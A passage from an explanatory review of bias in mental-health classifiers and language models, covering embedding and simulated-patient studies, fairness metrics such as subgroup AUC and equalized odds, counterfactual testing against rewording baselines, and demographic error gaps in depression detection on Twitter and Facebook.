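| African American | Schizoaffective disorder | 0.18 |
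| White | Alcoholism | 0.11 |
| Asian | Compulsive hoarding | 0.09 |

These results are suggestive at best. Some psychiatric term has to be the closest to every label, so "compulsive hoarding" at 0.09 may mean nothing. "Cisgender" is slightly closer to substance abuse than "queer" is, which weakens the apparent link between "queer" and substance abuse. Straw and Callison-Burch chose open-ended analogies to discover associations and acknowledge that the method can't establish statistical significance. When they repeated the GloVe analysis with larger versions of the embeddings, "suicide", "paranoia" and "substance use" stayed on the side of "homosexual" in all of them, but a pattern that placed female family terms closer to "innocent" than to "violent" did not hold.

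Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) ran a better-controlled test in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*. They tested RoBERTa, a widely used masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "___ has depression" and "___ takes medication for depression" and recorded the probability it gave to male and female words. The sentences covered 11 psychiatric diagnoses and, for comparison, 11 other conditions such as diabetes and stroke.

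Across the psychiatric sentences, female words got 32% of the probability and male words 19%. That gap of 13 percentage points compares with 4 for the other conditions, so most of it was specific to mental health. It was wider still in sentences about getting treatment. In the real world, women receive more mental-health diagnoses and men are less likely to seek help, so it is hard to say how much of the association is stereotype and how much is accurate. The test also measures which gender the model predicts given a diagnosis, whereas a classifier has to make a mental-health prediction from text that may mention gender.

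Pretraining on mental-health text changed the associations without eliminating them. In MentalRoBERTa, a version trained on Reddit posts about mental health, the gap shrank to 5 points. But in sentences expressing anger at a person with a mental illness, MentalRoBERTa gave female words 25% and male words 14%. ClinicalLongformer, trained on medical notes, favored male words for both psychiatric and other conditions, which suggests a general preference for male words. Lin and colleagues did not test whether these associations affect a classifier, and they warn against using their method to choose between models.

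### Simulated patients

Large language models can produce severity scores that reflect their associations. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) prompted four of them (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) to fill in questionnaires as simulated patients. Each patient was described only by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough presented each of the 120 combinations both as a clinician's intake form and as a first-person description, and each model answered every version 30 times, giving 28,800 responses.

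One of the questionnaires was the PHQ-8, which is scored from 0 to 24. Keough averaged the repeated answers for each combination of model and patient profile, then analyzed what explained the differences between these averages. Demographic factors accounted for 70.3% of the variance and the choice of model for 1.5%. About 23% came from interactions between the two, meaning that the models broadly agreed on which groups scored higher but differed in how much higher.

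The contrast between 70.3 and 1.5 is less alarming than it sounds, because the patients had only demographic characteristics and there was little else for the answers to depend on. The prompt also told the models to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms for that demographic group in the United States. The 70.3 figure therefore does not mean that identity would determine 70% of a score when a model reads a real post full of symptoms.

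Keough's comparison with real people is more informative. It uses the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a large government survey of American adults. The race and income rows below include only cisgender simulated patients.

| Group | Simulated mean | Mean among US adults |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Black | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Hispanic | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Asian | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Cisgender men | 6.6 | 2.5 |
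| Cisgender women | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Low income | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Middle income | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| High income | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Transgender men | 9.9 | No national data |
| Transgender women | 10.1 | No national data |

Depression scores were too high for every group with national data. Among the cisgender patients, 18.2% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of adults. None of their 14,400 responses reached 20, the start of the severe range, although about one in 170 adults scores that high. Only 16 responses in the whole study reached 20, all for transgender patients.

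Some of the inflation comes from comparing the predicted scores with a survey of the general public. People may admit less to the survey's interviewers, and the prompt described a screening, where real patients also score higher than the general public. Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain if the comparison were with ordinary primary-care patients. The prompt also described the low-income patients as being on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and real low-income adults on Medicaid average 5.5, not 4.3.

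These problems affect the differences between groups less, but the models still got some of those differences wrong. The gap between women and men was about right. The gap between low and high income was 2.0 points in the survey and 4.8 in the simulation. Black adults score 0.33 points above White adults in the survey, but in matched comparisons the simulated Black patients scored 0.13 points below the simulated White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the models did not assign more distress to every disadvantaged group.

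There is no adequate benchmark for transgender patients. On average, the models rated transgender women 2.7 points above cisgender women and transgender men 3.4 points above cisgender men. The difference between transgender and cisgender patients ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash, so the models can't all be right. If a model defaulted to such an average when a post contained little evidence, a transgender woman's score would start above the threshold of 10 before she described any symptoms. Keough did not give the models any posts, so the study did not test whether this happens.

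### When an association becomes an error

Researchers have repeatedly found that an association in a model predicts a classifier's behavior poorly, though it is a reason to suspect the classifier. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a standard measure of association in word embeddings with differences in error rates on several tasks and languages, and found a positive correlation only in very restricted settings. One objection was that the two kinds of measure used different words, so *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with matching words. The correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed near zero for detecting hate speech, which is closer to classifying a post by severity.

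Current language models can show the same gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight of them with Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. When guessing a person's social status from the surname alone, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more percentage points on high status for the elite names. But when it scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places and legal aid, the surname made practically no difference. Across the eight models, the strength of the association barely predicted the surname's effect on decisions (a correlation of 0.20, though eight models are too few to estimate it well).

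That result may understate the risk of bias in mental-health classifiers. Each of Abdullah X's candidates came with four kinds of relevant evidence, so the model could score them without relying on the surname. A post that says "I'm trans and I'm so tired" provides much less evidence, so an association with the word "trans" could affect the score more.

Sogancioglu and colleagues trained classifiers to detect depression, alcohol abuse and other conditions in hospital notes, then tested them on pairs of notes that differed only in gendered words. Their training data for alcohol abuse had 50 positive and 50 negative notes about men, but 10 positive and 50 negative notes about women. Using the same arithmetic as the invented example, being male would get a weight of ln(50/50) − ln(10/50), or about 1.61. One classifier, built on BERT, made different predictions for the two notes in 30 of 210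 pairs, and more often predicted alcohol abuse for the male version. When the researchers swapped the gendered words in the training notes, the bias reversed, which shows that the training data had caused it.

Their depression data had equal numbers of positive and negative notes for each gender, so the same arithmetic gives a weight of zero. But a classifier using Word2Vec still changed its answer in 4% of pairs, more often predicting "depressed" for women, and swapping the gendered words in the training notes did not reverse the direction. When the researchers removed those words from the training notes, the classifier changed its answer in 25% of pairs. It no longer had gendered words to learn from, so its predictions depended on what Word2Vec already associated with "she" and "he". The other three embeddings were much less affected, at 2% to 7%, and an embedding's measured bias did not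 predict the size of the effect.

For one patient whom human annotators had marked as depressed, the Word2Vec classifier trained on the original notes gave a 0.51 probability of depression with female pronouns and 0.48 with male ones. With a threshold of 0.5, this small difference meant that the classifier detected the depression only when the pronouns were female.

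## How is the bias measured?

Researchers measure unintended bias by comparing a classifier's errors across groups of posts or people, or by changing the identity mentioned in a post and checking whether the score changes. Comparing groups requires reliable labels and knowledge of which group each post or person belongs to. Editing a post requires neither, but the score may change because of the edit itself, regardless of which identity the post mentions.

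### AUC and what it can hide

AUC is the probability that a random positive post scores above a random negative one. It equals the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive post scores higher, counting each tie as half. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which is useful because platforms choose different thresholds, and some use scores only to order a queue.

Suppose a classifier scores 12 posts for severe distress. Six of them contain an identity term such as "gay", and the six without one are the background.

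| | Severely distressed (positive) | Not severely distressed (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Background posts | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Posts with the identity term | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.30 |

The six positive and six negative posts form 36 positive-negative pairs. The positive post scores higher in 33 of them, so the overall AUC is 0.92. Within both the background posts and the posts with the identity term, every positive scores above every negative, so the AUC for each group is 1.0. A developer who saw only these numbers would conclude that the classifier works well for everyone.

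But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags two of the three harmless posts with the identity term and none of the harmless background posts. Only a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 would perfectly separate the harmless posts with the term from the distressed ones, and the classifier would then miss two of the three distressed background writers.

Borkan and colleagues designed three versions of AUC that reveal this bias. In the table, B is the score of a random background post, G is the score of a random post with the identity term, and the plus and minus signs mark positive and negative posts.

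| Metric | Formula | Value in the example | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(G⁺ > G⁻) | 1.0 | The classifier can't recognize distress among identity posts |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(B⁺ > G⁻) | 0.67 | Harmless identity posts score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(G⁺ > B⁻) | 1.0 | Distressed identity posts score too low, so false negatives are likely |

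BPSN AUC is 0.67 because three of its nine pairs are in the wrong order. One harmless identity post scores 0.80, above the distressed background posts at 0.70 and 0.60, and another scores 0.65, above the one at 0.60.

The same pattern appeared in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. On short test sentences containing "gay", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BPSN AUC was 0.57. For "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time.

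Smaller shifts in scores can leave all three AUCs near 1. To detect them, Borkan and colleagues compare the group's posts with other posts that have the same label. Their positive average equality gap is ½ − P(B⁺ > G⁺), and the negative gap applies the same formula to negative posts. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no overall shift. In the example, the positive gap is 0.33 and the negative gap is 0.39, so posts with the identity term tend to score higher whether or not the writer is distressed. These metrics can still miss a group whose scores spread more widely around the same average.

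### Error rates at a threshold

Once a platform has chosen a threshold, researchers can compare error rates directly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that many later studies use. Let Y be the person's true condition (1 for depressed, 0 for not depressed), Ŷ the classifier's prediction and A the person's group. Equalized odds requires that

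P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a)

be the same in every group *a*, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. The groups then have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity is the weaker requirement that only the true positive rates be equal. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the example satisfies equal opportunity, because it flags all the distressed writers in both groups. It violates equalized odds, because its false positive rates are 0 and 67%.

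At least one depression study, by Aguirre and colleagues, wrongly describes equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, as equalizing only the false positive rate. Readers therefore can't tell whether the study's "opportunity" figures measure missed depression or false alarms. *Underneath the Numbers* (2024), a study of gender bias in language models that predict depression, defines the criterion correctly.

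The word "opportunity" fits the examples in the original paper, where a positive prediction brings a benefit such as a loan, but a depression flag may not be a benefit. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a framework for testing language models for bias, recommends comparing false negative rates when the resulting action helps people and false positive rates when it punishes them. A suicide alert can lead to a counsellor's message or an involuntary evaluation, so an audit of such alerts should compare both rates.

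Dixon and colleagues needed a summary for about 50 identity terms instead of two groups. They inserted each term into templates, such as "I am ___" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic), to make 77,000 test sentences. They then compared the error rates for each term *t* with the rates for the whole set:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

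Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and each sum runs over all the terms. If three equally common terms have false positive rates of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, the overall rate is 0.20 and the false positive equality difference is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. The difference is 0 if all the rates are equal.

These sums are hard to interpret on their own. They grow with the number of terms and don't show the direction of each gap or which term is responsible. Dixon and colleagues report a false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their original classifier, although the maximum for 50 terms is 50. They trained the model ten times, so the figure is presumably the total across all ten versions, which would make the average gap about 0.15 per term.

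A mental-health version of the test could pair "I'm ___ and had a quiet weekend" with "I'm ___ and can't see a reason to go on". A good result on such sentences would be only weak evidence that a classifier is unbiased. Borkan and colleagues found more bias in Perspective when they tested it on real comments than the templates had revealed. Human raters had labelled 450,000 of the comments for the identities mentioned in them.

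Other studies divide one group's rate by another's. *Context Matters* (2026), which tests depression detection from video, uses the equalized odds ratio. This measure divides the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, does the same for false positive rates, and takes the smaller result. A value of 1 is perfectly fair by this measure. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025), which uses recordings of brain activity, treats fairness ratios between 0.80 and 1.20 as acceptable.

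Such cutoffs can mislead. If a classifier detects 90% of depressed people in one group and 75% in another, the ratio is 0.83, which is acceptable by that rule, but the classifier misses 10% of depressed people in the first group and 25% in the second. False positive rates of 2% and 4% give a ratio of 0.50, which fails, although the difference affects only two in every hundred people who aren't depressed. Reporting the rates for each group avoids both problems.

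All these metrics measure errors against the labels, so they assume that the labels are correct. A classifier that matches the labels perfectly always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it is a weakness when the labels are proxies. For example, a classifier that exactly reproduces labels based on diagnosis disclosures shows no gap between groups, yet it misses most of the depressed people in any group whose members rarely disclose.

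Hardt and colleagues prove that tests based only on labels, predictions and group membership can't always distinguish between causes of a disparity. If a classifier has a high false positive rate for gay writers, the cause could be the word "gay", the topics they discuss or their style. A classifier also generally can't satisfy every fairness criterion at once, especially when base rates differ between groups.

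### What severity levels add

Overestimating and underestimating severity do different kinds of harm, but a plain error count doesn't distinguish between them. *RISE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing unfairness, uses a signed error, which is the predicted score minus the true label (1 or 0), and compares the median for each group. In the 12-post example, the median signed error is 0 for the background posts and +0.125 for the posts with the identity term.

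Ordered severity labels allow the same calculation. With indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt numbered from 0 to 3, the signed error is the predicted level minus the true level. Suppose a classifier rates 100 "behavior" posts from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "ideation" (too low) | 0 | 30 |
| Rated "behavior" (correct) | 70 | 70 |
| Rated "attempt" (too high) | 30 | 0 |
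| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean signed error | +0.30 | −0.30 |

Accuracy is the same in both groups, and so is mean absolute error, the average number of levels by which predictions are off. But under the psychiatrist's rubric that Krishnan and colleagues used, 30 people in group A who needed a prompt evaluation would get emergency care, while 30 in group B with the same need would get a safety plan and a scheduled follow-up. Krishnan and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement score that penalizes an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. It can't show this difference either, because it penalizes errors in both directions equally.

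Researchers should calculate signed errors separately for each true level. A classifier can't overestimate an "attempt" post, because that is the highest level, or underestimate an "indicator" post, because that is the lowest. A group with more "attempt" posts will therefore tend to have a lower average signed error, even if the classifier treats posts at the same level alike in every group.

*Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) counts any prediction below the true level as a false negative and any prediction above it as a false positive, and computes graded versions of precision and recall from these counts. The counts record the direction of each error but not its size, so rating an "attempt" post as "indicator" counts the same as rating it as "behavior".

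Researchers can also reduce several severity levels to yes-or-no questions, such as "attempt" against everything else. *Bring Your Own Prompts* recommends this approach for sensitive categories. But Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, argue that merging the remaining categories can hide differences between groups. For example, a classifier might wrongly label 20 posts "attempt" in each of two equally large groups. If all 20 are "behavior" posts in one group and "indicator" posts in the other, the false positive rates can be identical, although the second group's errors are much worse. Comparing each group's full table of true and predicted levels reveals this difference.

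A developer can combine the errors into one figure by giving each a weight. If underestimating by one level counts three times as much as overestimating by one, the average weighted error in the table is 0.30 for group A and 0.90 for group B. Choosing the weights is a clinical and ethical judgement that depends on how the prediction is acted on. A false alarm that displays a helpline number does much less harm than one that sends the police.

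Uncertain severity labels limit how precisely researchers can measure bias. When Krishnan and colleagues had three psychiatrists independently label the same 20 posts, each pair disagreed on two or three, always by one level. A single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts. If that psychiatrist tended to rate posts from one group a level too high, a classifier that did the same would look accurate.

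### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test asks whether a model's output changes when only the identity in a text changes. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic. For a severity score *s*, the effect on a post is

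s(post with the identity) − s(comparison post).

The test requires no severity labels and no information about the people who wrote the posts. A positive average change in score means that mentioning the identity raises predicted severity. Researchers often report a flip rate instead, which is the share of posts whose predicted label changes. This rate doesn't show whether predicted severity rose or fell, and it leaves out any change that doesn't cross the threshold.

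Researchers can introduce the identity in several ways, and each also changes something else.

| Variant | Example | What else changes | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | Add "I'm gay." to a post | Length, and the fact that the post states an identity at all | Add "I'm straight." and, separately, a neutral sentence such as "I'm left-handed." |
| Swapped word | Replace "my wife" with "my husband" | How common the phrase is and how natural the post sounds | Reword an equally large part of the post without changing its meaning |
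| Label outside the text | Tell the model "the text is from a Black person" | The instructions, which now draw attention to race | "The text is from a White person" and "the text is from a person" |

Stating any identity can change a score, so the comparison post should usually state a different identity. If adding "I'm gay." raises a score by 0.08 and adding "I'm straight." raises it by 0.06, the scores of the two posts differ by only 0.02.

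The edit must also leave the writer's situation unchanged. In "I told my parents I'm gay and they threw me out", replacing "gay" with "straight" changes what happened, so a different score may be reasonable. Posts about exams or insomnia are easier to use because identity has little to do with the problem.

A phrase inserted to test for bias can contradict the rest of the text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions and gave the questions to six language models. In 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, the answer differed from the one the same model gave without the opening. But the program inserted the age 45 whenever a question didn't start with a patient's age, even if the patient was a newborn. Some openings therefore contradicted the case, which could change an answer regardless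 of race. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test, not a clean causal intervention.

A counterfactual test that swaps identity terms can also miss bias triggered by dialect. A classifier would pass if replacing the word "Black" didn't change its predictions, even if it misclassified text written in African American Vernacular English.

### Comparing the identity with harmless rewording

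Language models can change their answers after edits that should make no difference, so a counterfactual test needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical exam cases in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. A small DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. The researchers then reworded one sentence in each original case without changing its meaning, altering about as much text as the gender swap had. The model changed its answer in 14.1% of the reworded cases, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

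Gender had a small effect on the answers of a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, which changed in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording (p = 0.04). Without the rewording as a baseline, a reader might attribute all 7.4 percentage points to gender instead of 1.4.

Yang and colleagues also repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an early language model. They used the model to decide whether to treat 50 patients, describing each patient in turn as a man and as a woman of each of four races. Five of the 28 comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference, and in four of those, harmless rewording also had a significant effect.

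That match doesn't prove that the racial effects were noise, because two significant effects can differ in size and direction. Comparing the effects directly is more informative. With rewording as the baseline, describing a man as Asian instead of White did not significantly increase the model's tendency to deny treatment (p = 0.43), but a test with only 50 patients could have missed a small effect.

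Their remedy is to test whether changing the identity affects the model more than harmless rewording does:

1. Make two edited copies of each text, one with the identity changed and one with a similar amount of text reworded.
2. Measure how far each copy moves the model's answer probabilities from those for the original. One suitable distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.
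3. For each text, subtract the distance for the reworded copy from the distance for the identity copy.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero.
5. Correct for the number of tests. With 12 tests, for example, require p < 0.05/12, or about 0.004, instead of p < 0.05.

Yang and colleagues resample the texts 1,000 times and check how often the identity edit still causes more flips than rewording does. A t-test won't work because the flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset.

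The amount of rewording affects how often a model's answer flips. When a small Llama model was asked whether a patient could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text increased from 5% to 60%. A one-word identity swap would therefore seem to have little effect compared with rewriting a whole paragraph.

Running the same prompt several times is a weaker control than rewording it, because it captures only the randomness in a model's answers. Yang and colleagues applied both controls to an earlier study of medical triage that had changed patients' gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than repeated runs of the original prompt, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond rewording. The other two effects came from adding exclamations and words like "really", not from changing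 gender.

Equal flip rates don't rule out bias. Suppose changing "straight" to "gay" raises the severity label of 15 of 100 posts and lowers none, while rewording raises 7 and lowers 8. Both edits have a flip rate of 15%, but only the identity edit consistently raises severity. Yang and colleagues detect this with a regression that estimates the average change in a given direction.

One test used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Making the subject of a biography female instead of male lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would answer "professor" by about 0.5. This changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording alone did, because the model was so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely mattered. The same shift would change more answers in a mental-health classifier with many scores near its threshold.

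The method has limits in mental health. Rewording "I'm exhausted" as "I'm tired" could reasonably lower a severity score, and such changes inflate the baseline, which can hide a real bias. The divergence test also requires a model's answer probabilities, which some companies don't provide, though researchers can still compare flip rates or numerical severity ratings. Either way, a result that isn't significant means only that the study couldn't distinguish the identity's effect from that of rewording. In the study by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, 20.3% of answers changed, but there was no rewording baseline, so how much of that is due to race or sex is unknown.

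### Missing, inferred and sparse demographic data

Comparing error rates across author groups requires knowing which group each author belongs to. Most social media datasets don't include that information, so some researchers infer it. Aguirre and colleagues used one classifier to predict race or ethnicity from the words in a person's tweets and another to predict gender. In tests on other data, the first was right 82.3% of the time and the second 83.3%.

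Random mistakes in inferring group membership make groups look more alike. Suppose a depression classifier detects 80% of depressed people in one group and 60% in another of equal size. If 18% of each inferred group belongs to the other, the measured rates are about 76% and 64%, so the measured gap is about 13 percentage points instead of 20.

Mistakes in inferring race are harder to correct for when they depend on how people write. A model that infers race from vocabulary is most confident about people whose vocabulary it strongly associates with one group. Aguirre and colleagues included only people whose race the model inferred with more than 95% confidence. This reduces mistakes, but it can exclude Black users who write like the average White user, so a measured racial gap may partly reflect dialect or topic.

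Using the same tweets to infer both race and depression can create a false link between the two. To check for this, Aguirre and colleagues randomly split each person's tweets, inferring demographics from one half and depression from the other. They also tried inferring race and gender from names. The depression classifiers performed similarly under all three approaches, which is reassuring, but all three relied on inference, and none could identify nonbinary or multiracial people.

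Even with accurate demographic data, small groups give imprecise results. If a classifier detects six of nine depressed people in a group, its measured true positive rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 88%. To reliably detect a difference between true rates of 80% and 70%, a study needs roughly 300 depressed people in each group. If 8.1% of people are depressed, the study would have to recruit about 3,700 people per group.

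Researchers often merge demographic groups to get more precise estimates, but this can hide differences between the groups. Aguirre and colleagues combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category, and *Context Matters* compared White people with everyone else. If a classifier detects 90% of depressed Asian users and 50% of depressed Black users, its detection rate for a merged group with equal numbers of each is 70%, which is 20 points from either group's actual rate.

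Narrow confidence intervals can also make results look more precise than they are. Aguirre and colleagues report 95% intervals as narrow as ±0.002 for F1 in a dataset of 2,800 people. They obtained these intervals by retraining the classifier on 100 random resamples of the training users. The intervals therefore appear to measure uncertainty in the average score across retraining runs, but not how much the score would change with different test users.

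Checking race and gender separately can miss errors that affect a combination of the two, such as Black women. But four racial groups, three genders and three sexual orientations already make 36 groups, many of them too small to measure. Grazioso and colleagues describe weighting each group's disparity by the size of the group. This prevents a few unusual results from dominating, but it also gives the smallest groups the least weight.

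## Do classifiers make more errors for some groups of authors?

Most studies of mental-health classifiers report a single score for everyone, so they can't show whether a classifier makes more errors for some groups. Straw and Callison-Burch (2020) reviewed 52 articles on language processing in mental health. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, 2023) reports that none of those articles broke down a model's results by demographic group.

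*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental-health conditions in text. Of these, 164 (82%) raised some concern about bias or clinical usefulness, mostly about the data. Only 41 (20%) raised concerns about three or more of the five stages of development in the review, from choosing a problem to what happens after deployment. These counts don't show how many studies tested for bias, since a study can mention unrepresentative data without comparing any error rates.

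The studies that do compare groups are few and mostly small, and they disagree about which groups fare worse.

### Two Twitter datasets, two different gaps

Aguirre and colleagues made the first such comparison for depression in 2021. They used two Twitter datasets built from diagnosis disclosures. CLPsych has 475 depressed users and 475 controls, and Multitask has 1,400 of each.

They first checked whether the datasets were representative. They estimated the makeup of a representative dataset by combining the demographics of American Twitter users with two national surveys of depression. In both surveys, women were almost twice as likely as men to be depressed. One survey found no significant difference by race, and the other found a rate 1.25 times as high among White people. Compared with either estimate, both datasets had too many women and White people and too few Hispanic people. The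 CLPsych training data contained no Hispanic men.

Part of this result depends on inferring race and gender from tweets. When the researchers instead inferred them from the names of 622 CLPsych users, Black people and men were overrepresented, and White people and women were underrepresented. Hispanic people were underrepresented with both methods.

They then trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset. Its inputs were word frequencies, word embeddings, topics, and counts from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anger and anxiety. The table shows each group's average F1 over 100 retraining runs.

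| Group | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of color | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of color | 0.76 | 0.45 |

In each dataset Aguirre and colleagues studied, depression classifiers scored far lower on one group of color than on all other groups. That group was women of color in CLPsych and men of color in Multitask. On the other group of color, the classifiers scored about as well as on White users or better, with women of color receiving the highest score in Multitask. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that depression classifiers perform worse on people of color in general.

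Researchers collected the two datasets in nearly the same way, so this reversal is hard to explain by how women of color write about depression. The small number of users is a more likely cause. Aguirre and colleagues warn that even the merged group of Asian, Black and Hispanic users is small enough to make the analysis less reliable.

F1 also complicates the comparison because it depends on the share of a group that is depressed. Suppose a classifier flags 75% of depressed people and 25% of everyone else in each of two groups. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second are depressed, F1 is 0.75 for the first and 0.38 for the second, although the error rates are identical. The controls aren't matched to the depressed users on race, so the share of depressed users could differ between racial groups.

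That can't be the whole explanation, because the error rates also differed. The classifier scored 0.21 on CLPsych and 0.13 on Multitask on a measure of unequal error rates averaged over all pairs of groups, where 0 means equal. The gaps were smaller with the two other ways of inferring race and gender, though people of color still generally scored lower.

### Does more data close the gap?

Aguirre and colleagues trained a classifier on a small, equal sample from each group, then gradually added people. With equal numbers from each group, it still made more errors for people of color than for White users, which suggests that having too few people of color in the training data does not fully explain the gap. Its performance on the smaller groups kept improving even after the researchers had added all their members and were adding only people from other groups, so some of what it learned from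 White users carried over.

Differences in language could account for the rest of the gap. Earlier work on these datasets had found that depressed people used more first-person pronouns than controls. Aguirre and colleagues repeated the comparison within each group:

- In CLPsych, depressed people of color used first-person pronouns about as often as controls of color did.
- In Multitask, this was true only of men of color.
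- Words for negative emotion, anger and swearing distinguished depressed users from controls in Multitask only among White people.
- Anxiety words distinguished them in all four Multitask groups.

Because the groups are so small, the failure to find differences is weak evidence. Groups without the pronoun marker also didn't always have more errors. Men of color in CLPsych lacked it, and the classifier still reached an F1 of 0.76 for them. When the researchers trained the CLPsych classifier on one type of input at a time, women of color scored between 0.41 and 0.47 every time, so no single type of input was responsible for their low scores.

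### Boy bands and awards shows

Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked for the cause in what people tweeted about. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to extract 50 topics from each dataset. Then they checked which topics were more common among depressed users in each group, and which were common among users whom a depression classifier misclassified.

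Some topics were associated with depression in ways that made clinical sense. In Multitask, a topic about mental health was more common among depressed users in every group except men of color, and a topic about weight and body image was more common among depressed women. School and sports were more common among controls in all four groups. Among men of color, however, the topics most associated with depression included the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer.

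The errors clustered around pop-culture topics. Among men of color in Multitask, misclassified users accounted for 95% of the One Direction topic, compared with 9% among White women. In CLPsych, misclassified users accounted for 71% of a topic about Justin Bieber and the MTV awards among women of color, and for 70% of a topic about the People's Choice Awards among White men. Aguirre and Dredze conclude that fan topics and short-lived events, which are unrelated to depression, cause classification errors.

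The One Direction figures don't fit that explanation well. Depressed users accounted for 99.7% of the topic among men of color. If both percentages cover the same people, nearly all of the topic came from depressed men whom the classifier missed. But One Direction was associated with depression in this dataset, so tweeting about the band should have made the classifier more likely to flag them. Men of color were the smallest group in the data, so a few devoted fans whom the classifier missed for some other reason could produce both percentages.

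A topic of words from African American Vernacular English is similarly hard to interpret. In CLPsych, misclassified users accounted for 58% of the topic among women of color and 25% among White women. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the classifier had seen too few examples of the dialect and overreacted to it. That is plausible, but the 58% may partly reflect a high overall error rate, since Aguirre and colleagues' F1 for women of color in this dataset was only 0.41. If a classifier gets about half of a group wrong, misclassified users will account for about half of almost any topic in that group.

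The same topic appeared among people labelled as White women, as did an Arabic one. Aguirre and Dredze take this as a sign that some of the inferred races were wrong.

### Black and White users on Facebook

A better test needs people who state their own race and whose depression is measured with a questionnaire. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 Americans who reported their race, filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups had similar ages and the same proportion of women (76%). The average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, which is mild depression.

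Rai and colleagues also report that the groups had written similar amounts of text, with a median of about 14,300 words per participant in the White group and 12,600 in the Black group. They trained one model on each group to predict PHQ-9 scores from words, phrases, LIWC categories and topics, then tested each model on people from both groups whose posts it had not seen. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

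| Training group | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best of these models is crude. Its correlation of 0.39 for White participants means that its predictions account for about 15% of the variation in their scores. For Black participants, the correlation is 0.13, and the predictions account for less than 2% of the variation. With 434 people in each group, this difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Models that used BERT embeddings showed the same pattern. When trained on White participants, they had correlations of 0.35 for White participants and 0.10 for Black participants.

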